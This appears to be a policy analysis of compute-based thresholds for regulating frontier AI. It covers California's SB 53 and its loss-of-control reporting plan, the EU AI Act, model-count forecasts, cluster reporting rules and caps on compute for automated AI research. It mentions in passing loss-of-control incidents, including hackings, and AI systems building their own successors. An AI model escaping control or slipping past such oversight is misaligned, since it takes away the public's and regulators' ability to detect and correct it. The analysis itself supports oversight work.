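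California's review deals mainly with which kinds of incidents to report. Governor Newsom ordered it on September 18 and asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the review with four outside experts, and the governor's office published it on November 18. The summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations for wider incident reporting, state safety standards, emergency shutdowns and a power to limit AI systems that develop their own successors, but no new compute threshold.

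Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the reporting rule would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and would cut the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two. The harm requirement would then no longer be an obstacle to reporting the Hugging Face case.

The plan might still not cover models below the threshold. The governor's office describes baseline standards for all AI companies, while Wiblin says the plan covers every large frontier company. If the eventual bill reuses SB 53's definitions, a loss of control involving a model trained with less than 10^26 operations could still go unreported, however harmful it was. The plan is not yet law, and the legislature returns on December 7. Other laws do apply to such cases. Wiblin says California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the attacks, but a lawsuit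 comes too late to warn the state.

### Whether compute still ranks developers

Defenders of compute as a measure can accept that 10^26 is now the wrong threshold and still argue that compute identifies the leading developers. Better algorithms let a small developer match last year's leading models, but they also let the developer with the most compute build a better model than before. Similarly, a company with more chips can run more attempts at inference, and a stronger teacher model generally produces stronger students through distillation. If all developers benefit proportionally, their ranking stays the same even though the compute needed for a given capability changes.

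The argument needs efficiency to be similar across companies. What a training run achieves depends roughly on the product of two quantities:

effective compute = operations × efficiency

Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a rival uses 6 × 10^25. If their methods are equally efficient, the larger run is ahead by a factor of 3.3. If the rival's methods are four times as efficient, its run is equivalent to 2.4 × 10^26 of the first developer's operations, and it takes the lead while staying below California's threshold. Ranking by compute fails whenever the developer with the smaller run has an efficiency advantage larger than the gap in compute. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but it hasn't said by how much.

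Ranking single models is harder than ranking companies. Pre-training loss puts GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order, but both belong to OpenAI, so a regulator interested in developers would have picked the right company either way. This helps the case for compute thresholds. But if more chips keep a developer ahead because they allow more experiments, more inference and better teacher models, then a ranking of developers has to use their total computing capacity rather than their largest training run. Even a perfect ranking would support a relative threshold, which rises as the largest runs grow, rather than a fixed one of 10^26 operations.

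A fair test would compare training compute with capability scores across all the leading models from the same half-year. Comparing models from different years would be misleading, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Every developer would have to count training compute in the same way, including the compute used for attempts during reinforcement learning. Every model would also need the same inference budget in the tests, because a high score might otherwise reflect only longer reasoning.

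With ten models, the rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance. A much lower figure would be evidence against using compute to rank models, though ten is a small sample. Distilled models should be grouped separately because their compute totals omit most of the compute used to train their teacher models.

According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar pre-training losses. If OpenAI published the pre-training compute of both, the ratio would directly measure how much its methods had improved between them. Anthropic could do the same for any two of its models with equal losses, and comparing the two companies' ratios would help show whether efficiency differs enough to change a ranking.

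The European Commission may already be able to run part of the test. Providers must give it compute estimates for models above 10^25 FLOP, which should include any models sold in Europe that fall between that figure and California's threshold. The Commission would still need to match those estimates with capability tests at a fixed inference budget, and to choose one method of counting compute for cases where the 30% margin could change a model's rank.

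## Models above the line that are no longer at the frontier

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training compute keeps getting cheaper. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million H100 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $14 million, and 10^26 operations cost $140 million. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use an estimate that AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the price of a chip-hour stays the same, 10^25 operations will cost about $3 million in three years, and 10^26 will cost $14 million after 4.6 years. By then, many companies with no ambition to lead the field could afford to train a model above either threshold.

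This error persists under California's definition of a frontier developer, because the phrase "has trained" has no end date. Under a literal reading, a company that crosses the line once in 2026 is still a frontier developer in 2032, even if it has fallen far behind.

### A forecast to 2028

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed each line. Their method has four steps:

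1. Total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4-fold, with three times the weight) and the growth of training compute from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold).
2. Training released models takes 40% of that compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. The year's largest model usually takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute, typically about 16%.
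4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest share about 90% of the training compute, the next tenfold band gets about 9%, and so on. A program draws models at random from each band until it has used up the band's share.

They ran this 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contains 90% of the results.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
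|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The latest count Kumar and Manning cite, from Epoch AI in April 2025, is about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Straight lines from their end-2024 figures (23 and none) to their median forecasts for end-2025 pass almost exactly through both numbers. This supports the forecast's starting point, but the count dates from the month of the forecast, so it can't test the later years. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% range. However, they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which makes the check weaker evidence.

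More recent evidence suggests that the forecast figures for 10^26 may be too high. If Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below that line, as Sam McCandlish says, at least one leading company is releasing fewer very large models than a simple extrapolation would imply. Fewer models than forecast will also cross the line if the share of compute that developers use to train released models falls faster than Kumar and Manning assumed.

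Other errors make the forecast's count too low or too high. Its database includes only notable models, so it misses some ordinary ones, which matter most when judging whether a threshold covers too many models. But the forecast also includes models sold only in China, which EU and American rules wouldn't cover, and image and video generators, which may not count as general-purpose AI. It also counts models rather than companies, and one company may release several in a year.

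The number of frontier models could also be rising, so rising totals alone don't show over-inclusion. The next table compares the estimated number of new models above each line each year with Kumar and Manning's median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. The estimates are approximate because they come from subtracting each year's median total from the next year's.

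| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within tenfold of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

If "frontier" means trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, about two thirds of the new models above the EU's line in 2025 were at the frontier, but fewer than a third of the new models above it in 2028 will be. The 10^26 line covered at most half of the frontier models in 2025, but by 2028 more than half of the models it newly covers will be behind the frontier.

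### A line that follows the largest run

A relative threshold avoids this drift. Kumar and Manning describe one in which the regulator looks up the largest training run to date and, for the next three months, covers every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

If the largest training run used 6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is one tenth of that, or 6 × 10^25. A new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is therefore covered, although it is below California's threshold. If a company then completes a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 at the next reset. After that, a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is not covered, and neither is one trained with 2 × 10^26, which California would cover.

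Under a rule that counts models trained with compute within tenfold of the largest run, the median forecast is steady at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Tightening the limit to about threefold gives 6 to 8 models a year, and loosening it to about 32-fold gives 20 to 24. A regulator could use these forecasts to plan staffing, but not with much confidence, because the 90% range for the tenfold rule in 2028 is 7 to 35 models, which is proportionally wider than the range for the EU's fixed threshold. Past counts also varied, from 7 models in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023.

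The rule also depends on the amount of compute used in the largest training run, which companies keep private. If a regulator relied on the hardware-based estimate of 9 × 10^26 operations for an Anthropic run on Colossus 1, and knew of no larger run, the threshold would be 9 × 10^25. But if the true figure were below 10^26, the threshold should have been below 10^25. Overestimating the largest run therefore exempts models that the rule should cover. Mandatory reports to the regulator would reduce this problem, but if the regulator then published an exact threshold, anyone could multiply it by ten to find the leader's total. The regulator could round the threshold, though this would make it less precise.

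Developers would also have little notice of changes. A rival's unannounced run could change a model's legal status between the start of training and its release. Since the largest run to date can only grow, such a change would usually remove duties, unless the regulator was correcting an earlier overestimate. Losing duties is easier on companies than gaining them, but the rule would give one developer an odd power over its competitors' obligations. A single enormous run could free all of them, even if the resulting model was mediocre. For example, a run of 2 × 10^27 operations would raise the line to 2 × 10^26 and exclude the frontier Claude models that McCandlish describes.

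The more basic objection is that a model doesn't become safer when someone else trains a bigger one. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the distance to the frontier. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations can help someone design a biological weapon, a successor with the same ability is just as useful for that purpose two years later. The case for dropping such a model is stronger when defences improve along with the frontier. For example, newer models can find and repair software flaws that an older model could exploit, though this helps only if the software's owners install the repairs. A relative threshold makes sense for duties meant to give regulators early knowledge of new abilities, but much less sense for duties meant to contain a known danger.

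### Who can revise the number

The EU has the quicker procedure. Article 51 of the AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act (a regulation that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law) when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Possible reasons listed in the article include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can veto the change within three months and can extend that period by another three. The threshold is still the original 10^25.

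Article 52 of the Act also allows a provider whose model crosses the threshold to argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. This could exempt an ordinary model without changing the threshold, but the provider has to prepare the argument and the Commission has to assess it. With dozens of new models a year, that could become a lot of work for both.

In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, with yearly advice from the California Department of Technology. The first advice is due by January 1, 2027, and the state's listing showed none filed as of August 2026. Even if the department recommends a new threshold on time and legislators pass an ordinary bill in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028.

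In comments on a California expert group's draft report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends keeping a threshold current through a purpose clause, periodic reviews, and a body that is responsible for updating it and has the information and expertise to do so. SB 53 states a purpose for its definitions and requires a yearly review. But the department that conducts the review can only advise, and developers don't have to tell the state how much compute they used. The department may therefore have to recommend a threshold without knowing which models are above the current one.

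### The dispute over 10^25

American proposals mostly kept the 10^26 threshold through the summer of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June, used it to define frontier models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did the same. The main proposal to lower the threshold came from a company that it would cover.

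In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends federal duties for developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 training operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, in which case a capability threshold might make sense.

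Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked the compute threshold the next day. Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). In September, Sacks had already objected to evaluators policing "competitors who aren't even at the frontier", and said that only Anthropic and OpenAI were at the frontier (post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)).

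Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, saying that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He warned that compliance costs would burden small firms more than rich laboratories, giving the laboratories an advantage.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says the money floors in the June proposal exclude start-ups and concludes that the proposal covers a small number of developers. The floors would exclude start-ups from the bill only if the bill also contains them. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal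 affairs team, called the bill a translation of the framework into legislative language but added that it leaves out some of what Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino responded to four main criticisms, none of which concerned the effect on start-ups.

These statements make it likely, but not certain, that the draft contains the floors. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), attributes the floors to the framework and refers only to "covered developers" when it describes the bill. The table therefore tests the objection on four invented companies under the bill with the floors, the bill without them, and California's current law.

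| Company | Largest model (FLOP) | AI revenue | Yearly AI R&D | 10^25 alone | 10^25 with Anthropic's floors | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | $80 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software company | 1.5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $300 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Rich laboratory without sales | 3 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
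| Smaller laboratory | 1.2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $600 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

If the bill has no floors, Sacks is right about the start-up. The problem could also affect companies that only fine-tune downloaded models. They might count as developing a model that required more than 10^25 operations, depending on how the bill attributes the original training.

With the money floors, the objection fails for the start-up but is still partly right about the software company. That company earns a lot from AI and has trained one ordinary model, yet it would have to publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator. More companies will be in its position as AI revenue spreads through the software industry, particularly since the framework's scope provisions don't define "AI-derived revenue". A company with $500 million in AI revenue can already afford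 the roughly $14 million for 10^25 operations. The compute condition will exclude fewer and fewer of these companies, so the money floors will mostly determine which ones are covered. Even so, "most of Silicon Valley" greatly exaggerates how many companies the rule would cover.

A lower compute line doesn't always make a law broader. California's law covers the smaller laboratory, but Anthropic's floors would exclude it. According to Baker Botts, the draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. If the override applied even to companies outside the federal rules, the laboratory could lose its state duties without gaining federal ones.

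Sacks's figure of 10^27 is also doubtful. Sacks names Anthropic as one of the two companies at the frontier, but according to McCandlish, most of its 2026 models are less than ten times above the proposed line. A threshold near 10^27, a hundred times that line, would exclude start-ups but also miss most of Anthropic's models.

Sacks has a stronger argument about costs, because Anthropic's framework ties audits, security programmes and regular reports to a single threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead divides its duties among three tiers. The highest tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that it would cover roughly five companies. LawAI also recommends combining compute thresholds with tiers and exemptions.

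### Why no single number fixes both errors

The EU's AI Act gives two reasons for revising a training-compute threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more ordinary models cross it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

In an invented example of seven models, three are at the frontier and were trained with 4 × 10^26, 7 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. The other four are ordinary and were trained with 2 × 10^26, 5 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

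| Threshold | Frontier models missed | Ordinary models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0 | 4 |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 2 | 0 |

A single threshold can separate frontier models from ordinary ones without error only if every frontier model used more compute than every ordinary one. Here the ranges overlap, so a legislator can choose a better or worse compromise between missing frontier models and including ordinary ones, but can't eliminate both errors. A relative threshold has the same limitation, because on any given day it is also a single number.

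The forecast's median estimates for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10^25, 24 above 10^26 and two above 10^27. Raising the EU's line from 10^25 to California's 10^26 would therefore remove about 50 models from automatic coverage, and on McCandlish's account some of them would be at the frontier.

A second criterion can distinguish between models that training compute alone can't. If start-ups made the ordinary models trained with 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, financial minimums would exclude both without changing the compute threshold. But these minimums would also exclude the frontier model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP if a start-up had made it, perhaps by distilling a larger company's model.

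## Reporting on clusters and total capacity

A large cluster takes months or years to build, so a government can find out about it well before anyone decides which model to train on it. The United States tried to use this lead time in a 2023 executive order and a 2024 proposed rule, and California tried in a 2024 bill, but none of the three is in force. In November 2026, California's government recommended that developers disclose how much of their computing power goes to automating AI research.

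### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters as well as on training runs. Under its text in the Federal Register (2023), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to tell the government that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The order told the Commerce Department to define such clusters and keep the definition current. Until then, it covered any set of machines that met three conditions:

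- The machines are together in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connects them, directly or through other machines in the set.
- Their theoretical maximum speed for training AI is 10^20 operations per second.

A company had to report such a cluster even if it had trained nothing on it. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of exactly this speed performs 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the order in effect covered any company with machines that could produce a reportable model within a month.

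The order also used the cluster test in a clause that required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer training a model that could help with cyberattacks. Under the interim definition, a model qualified only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the test. The cluster test on its own had extended reporting to companies that had trained nothing, but here it excluded some large training runs. A foreign customer who rented 50,000 H100s could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in about four months, and the model would fall outside the definition because the cluster was too slow to meet the test.

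An American developer had to report a training run above 10^26 on any hardware. Harned writes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note, that the 10^26 line applies only to training in a data centre of this speed, but that restriction belongs to the clause on foreign customers.

The order also didn't specify the precision of the arithmetic. A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at the chip's 16-bit peak, about 50,500 at its 8-bit peak, and about 25,000 at the 8-bit data-sheet figure that assumes sparsity. In September 2024 the largest known site, Colossus 1, had 100,000 H100-equivalents, which put it just below the threshold at 16-bit precision and well above it at 8-bit.

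### The Commerce Department's quarterly notices

In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it knew of, and that September it proposed a permanent reporting system. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would require a company to notify the department by email each quarter if it was using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, was acquiring a cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The department would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last notice of such activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

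This timetable works well for clusters. The notice due on April 15 covers plans up to October 15, and the next one, due on July 15, covers plans up to January 15. Any cluster that a company plans at least six months ahead therefore first appears in a notice three to six months before it arrives. Training runs are harder to catch in time. A company with a site the size of Colossus 2 could decide on April 16 to start a run of 10^26 operations, finish it two days later and first report it in July.

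The proposal dropped the cluster test's requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, which widens the test to sites with fast enough links between them. It also raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which narrows the test, and excluded sparsity from the speed calculation. It still did not specify the precision of the arithmetic.

The topics that the department had to ask about all concern models: training activities, the protection of model parameters, the results of safety tests and other risks. Oddly, none covers a cluster's location, speed or users, although the order had called for the first two. The list was a minimum, so the department could have asked more, but a company with a huge cluster and no models would have had almost nothing to report on the listed topics.

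The Commerce Department had not finalised the rule by November 2024, when AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, recorded its text in the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule two months later.

### California's vetoed duties for cloud companies

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, put its cluster duties on whoever operated the machines. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) uses the order's figures, 100 gigabits per second and 10^20 operations per second, but has no single-site condition. An operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator then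 had to:

1. record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the cluster for;
2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat this before each later use of that size;
3. keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
4. be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill thus required cloud companies to keep records for the state but not to send regular reports. Its trigger has one clear advantage over a run-level threshold. If a customer trained 20 models at 5 × 10^25 operations each, the total would be 10^27, enough to train a covered model, so the operator would have to identify that customer. The operator would then correctly conclude that the customer didn't intend to train a covered model, but the attorney general could still ask for the records. A company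 that used only its own cluster had no customers and so had no such duties.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, citing the risk of stifling innovation and the danger that smaller, exempt models could also pose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026). SB 53 followed a year later. A CalMatters story republished by KPBS describes it as a compromise in favour of transparency. None of the six main duties that National Law Review lists for SB 53 concerns clusters or the companies that rent them out.

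### Limits in proposed international agreements

Proposals for international agreements on AI set hardware limits ranging from 16 chips to about 100,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey published in July by the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight such proposals. Four include compute figures, and three of those limit hardware: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and an essay by Aguirre.

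The table pairs each hardware limit with the training-compute limit that has the same consequence in the same proposal. The last column shows how long a cluster exactly at the hardware limit would take to reach the training-compute limit, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 and 40% utilisation.

| Instrument | Consequence | Hardware limit | Approximate H100s | Training limit (FLOP) | Time to reach it |
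|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 | 10^22 | 18 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 10^25 | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre | Licence | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 10^25 | 9.5 months |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 10^27 | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre | Ban | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 10^27 | 9.5 months |
| Executive Order 14110 | Report | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 10^26 | 29 days |

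Much of the spread in the limits comes from differences in what they trigger. Aguirre would ban clusters at the same speed at which the American order only required a report. The proposals also reflect different views of how much training is dangerous. Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, would prohibit training above 10^24 operations. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27.

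The last column shows that, under the limits of Miotti and colleagues, a cluster small enough to need no licence would take nearly eight years to reach the amount of training that requires one. Nobody would do that, so the speed limit is the main constraint and the limit on operations is a backup. Under the American order, by contrast, a cluster just below the reporting speed could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. This was acceptable because the training run itself had to be reported.

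Very low limits also guard against pooling. A thousand owners with 16 chips each have 16,000 between them, and a treaty that ignores small holdings provides no way to tell whether someone is combining them. Better algorithms strengthen the case for a low limit, because they reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. But the rule would reach many people. At $2 per chip-hour, 16 H100s cost about $280,000 a year, which many universities and small firms can afford. A 16-chip limit would be useless for identifying frontier developers, but Scher and colleagues propose it to account for every chip that could contribute to a violation.

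### Four hard cases

A site that only serves customers meets all the American cluster tests, because they measure the machines' capacity for training, not their actual use. This is over-inclusive if lawmakers want to find frontier developers, but not if they want to know who could start a large training run at short notice. It does little harm under the order, which asked for only a few facts about the site. Another federal order, on building data centres (Federal Register, 2025), also doesn't distinguish training from other AI uses. It defines a project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data. At the sites for which Epoch AI publishes estimates, that much power typically runs about 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents, which puts their capacity close to the 10^20 figure.

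The order fails most plainly when training is spread across several sites. Three linked data centres with 40,000 H100s each have a combined 16-bit speed of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, but no single one comes near the limit. SB 1047 and the 2024 proposal would count them together if the links were fast enough. Harned points to research on training over slower connections, including Google's DiPaCo, and this research weakens any test based on networking speed.

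In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, perhaps every few seconds. In low-communication training, each site works alone for many steps and then exchanges results with the others. A model with one trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, is 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Sending all of it over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, which is too long to do after every step but takes up only about 4% of the time if done once an hour. A developer that accepted some loss of quality could therefore link its sites at exactly 100 gigabits per second, which is not "over 100", and stay outside all three tests. A domestic run above 10^26 would still be reportable under the order, but a foreign cloud customer's would not, because the clause for foreign customers also requires a qualifying cluster.

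No networking threshold would count unlinked clusters together. A company with 15 separate clusters of 40,000 H100s each has 600,000 chips but nothing to report under any of these cluster tests. Only a rule on total capacity would reveal that total.

A developer that rents a cluster may go unreported even when the cluster itself is reported. The order applied to those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster, and it isn't clear that renting one counts as possession. If it doesn't, Oracle would report the site in Abilene but OpenAI, which uses it, would not. This under-inclusion is serious because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity. SB 1047 handled the problem better by making the operator identify the customer, though only if the state asked. A rule on total capacity could require reports from both owner and tenant. SpaceXAI and Anthropic would then both list the chips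 at Colossus 1, and the regulator would match the entries and count the chips once.

Whether capacity abroad would be reported depends on who owns it. The 2024 proposal covered American companies "including foreign branches", so it would cover an American company's data centre in another country even if the centre served only local customers. It might not cover a subsidiary incorporated abroad, because that is a separate legal entity. The clause on foreign customers would cover a foreign developer that rents from an American cloud company, directly or through a foreign reseller. None of these provisions would cover Huawei's site at Horinger, whose capacity could be counted only through an international agreement or intelligence work.

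| Case | Order's own cluster report | 2024 proposal | SB 1047's operator duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site that only serves customers | Over-covers | Over-covers | Over-covers if one customer uses enough |
| Three linked sites of 40,000 H100s | Misses | Covers if links exceed 300 Gbit/s | Covers if links exceed 100 Gbit/s |
| Tenant of someone else's cluster | Covers the site, probably misses the tenant | Same, unless the tenant's run exceeds 10^26 | Covers, but the state must ask |
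| Foreign company's own cluster abroad | Probably misses | Misses | Probably misses |

### Reporting how capacity is used

A list of clusters doesn't show what they are used for, which matters more now that developers use their models to do AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, October 2026) finds no systematic reporting of how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI.

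California's November recommendations would change this. According to CalMatters, they would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Wiblin adds that the disclosures would be quarterly and would show how a company divides its computing power. The state could then cap the share used by AI systems doing AI research if it judged the risk unacceptable. When Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, welcomed the plan, he named several parts of it but not the cap.

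Such a disclosure doesn't depend on the size of any training run, so it could reveal frontier work that never crosses 10^26. But if the legislature reuses SB 53's definitions, the 10^26 threshold will still determine who has to file.

Lawmakers also have to define automated AI research, and Wiblin warns that companies could evade a loose definition by relabeling their work. By AI 2027's guesses, a leading company would report 5–10% of its compute if only the AI researchers count, 40–45% if the experiments they run count too, and 60–65% if synthetic data is also included. A 20% cap would have no effect under the first definition but would force the company to cut this compute by at least half under the other two.

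Shares can also mislead without amounts. A company that uses 10% of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents for automated research uses 150,000, while a company that uses half of its 200,000 uses only 100,000. A developer near a cap on its share could stay under it by renting more chips to serve customers, without reducing its research. The state would need both the share and the total capacity.

Companies can measure at least some of this. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, that about 30,000 AI agents work inside the company at any time, and that safety monitoring takes 6–12% of its computing resources, depending on the task (Scripps News, *AI is now building its own successor*). The 26% figure doesn't measure compute, however, and a few large experiments may use more compute than thousands of small coding tasks.

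If automated research passed a danger threshold, Fist and colleagues would instead use such information to give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A regulator would also need to know where the resources are going, and defining the boundary between risky and useful research would become even more important.

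### What reporting costs and who can check it

The paperwork costs little compared with the computing. Commerce estimated that its 2024 rule would apply to at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. Even at $200 an hour for staff time, all the reports for a year would cost $1 million, the same as renting a cluster of 100,000 H100s for five hours at $2 per chip-hour.

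SB 1047 required more of cloud companies. They routinely collect names and payment details, but they don't routinely judge what a customer intends to train, and a shutdown could interrupt services that the customer's own clients rely on. The penalties were light by comparison, with a maximum of $50,000, or 15 minutes of rent for that cluster, for an operator's first violation.

Confidentiality is a bigger worry for developers. The location and approximate size of the largest sites are already public, so reporting them reveals little. But competitors would value a quarterly breakdown of research, training and customer use, because they could see where a company expects progress and how strong its sales are. Commerce called the information it wanted extremely sensitive and promised the protection of the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president finds that secrecy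 would harm national defence. A state that collects quarterly figures would need comparable protection and would have to secure its own systems against hackers.

Outsiders can check reports about large sites more easily than reports about small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. Their main evidence is a single program for classifying satellite images, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like that of a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

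Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility company, but cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw power around the clock. Detection is harder when an owner deliberately hides a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sales records can help find what satellite images miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace some of the other 4.5 million with more work. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is fairly easy to check from outside when the machines are at one site, because such a site is about ten times larger than the smallest that satellites reliably show. To check a limit of 16 chips, inspectors would have to track every chip from the factory.

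Imagery and power use can show that a site is running, and so whether a reported total is plausible, but they reveal very little about how a company divides its capacity. An auditor can check the reported share for customers against sales records, and the rest should be training and research. To tell experiments designed by an AI system from those designed by a person, someone has to examine the company's internal records of which jobs ran on which chips and who or what started them. Under California's plan, licensed outside evaluators would have sufficient access to the models and would give the state unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature would still have to make sure that this access includes the computing records.

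## Defining the frontier by developer or by tested capability

Legislators can also identify frontier AI without measuring compute. A law can cover a company based on its research spending or revenue (a developer test) or a model based on what it can do (a capability test).

In ordinary use, "frontier" refers to capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025), published three months before SB 53 became law, defines frontier models as the most capable general-purpose models. One of its examples is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, that model would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, 33 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The state's definition therefore almost certainly excludes a model that California's own advisers considered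 frontier. The advisers also recommended that policymakers be ready to replace a metric as well as update its value.

### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a detailed case for a developer test. Reduced to its steps, it runs like this:

1. The main purpose of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to learn about risks early.
2. Many of those risks come from how a company works as a whole.
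3. Training compute is a worsening guide to which models are dangerous, and nobody has found a better technical measure.
4. A few large companies do most frontier work, and that group changes slowly.
5. So the law should select companies by a characteristic such as research spending.

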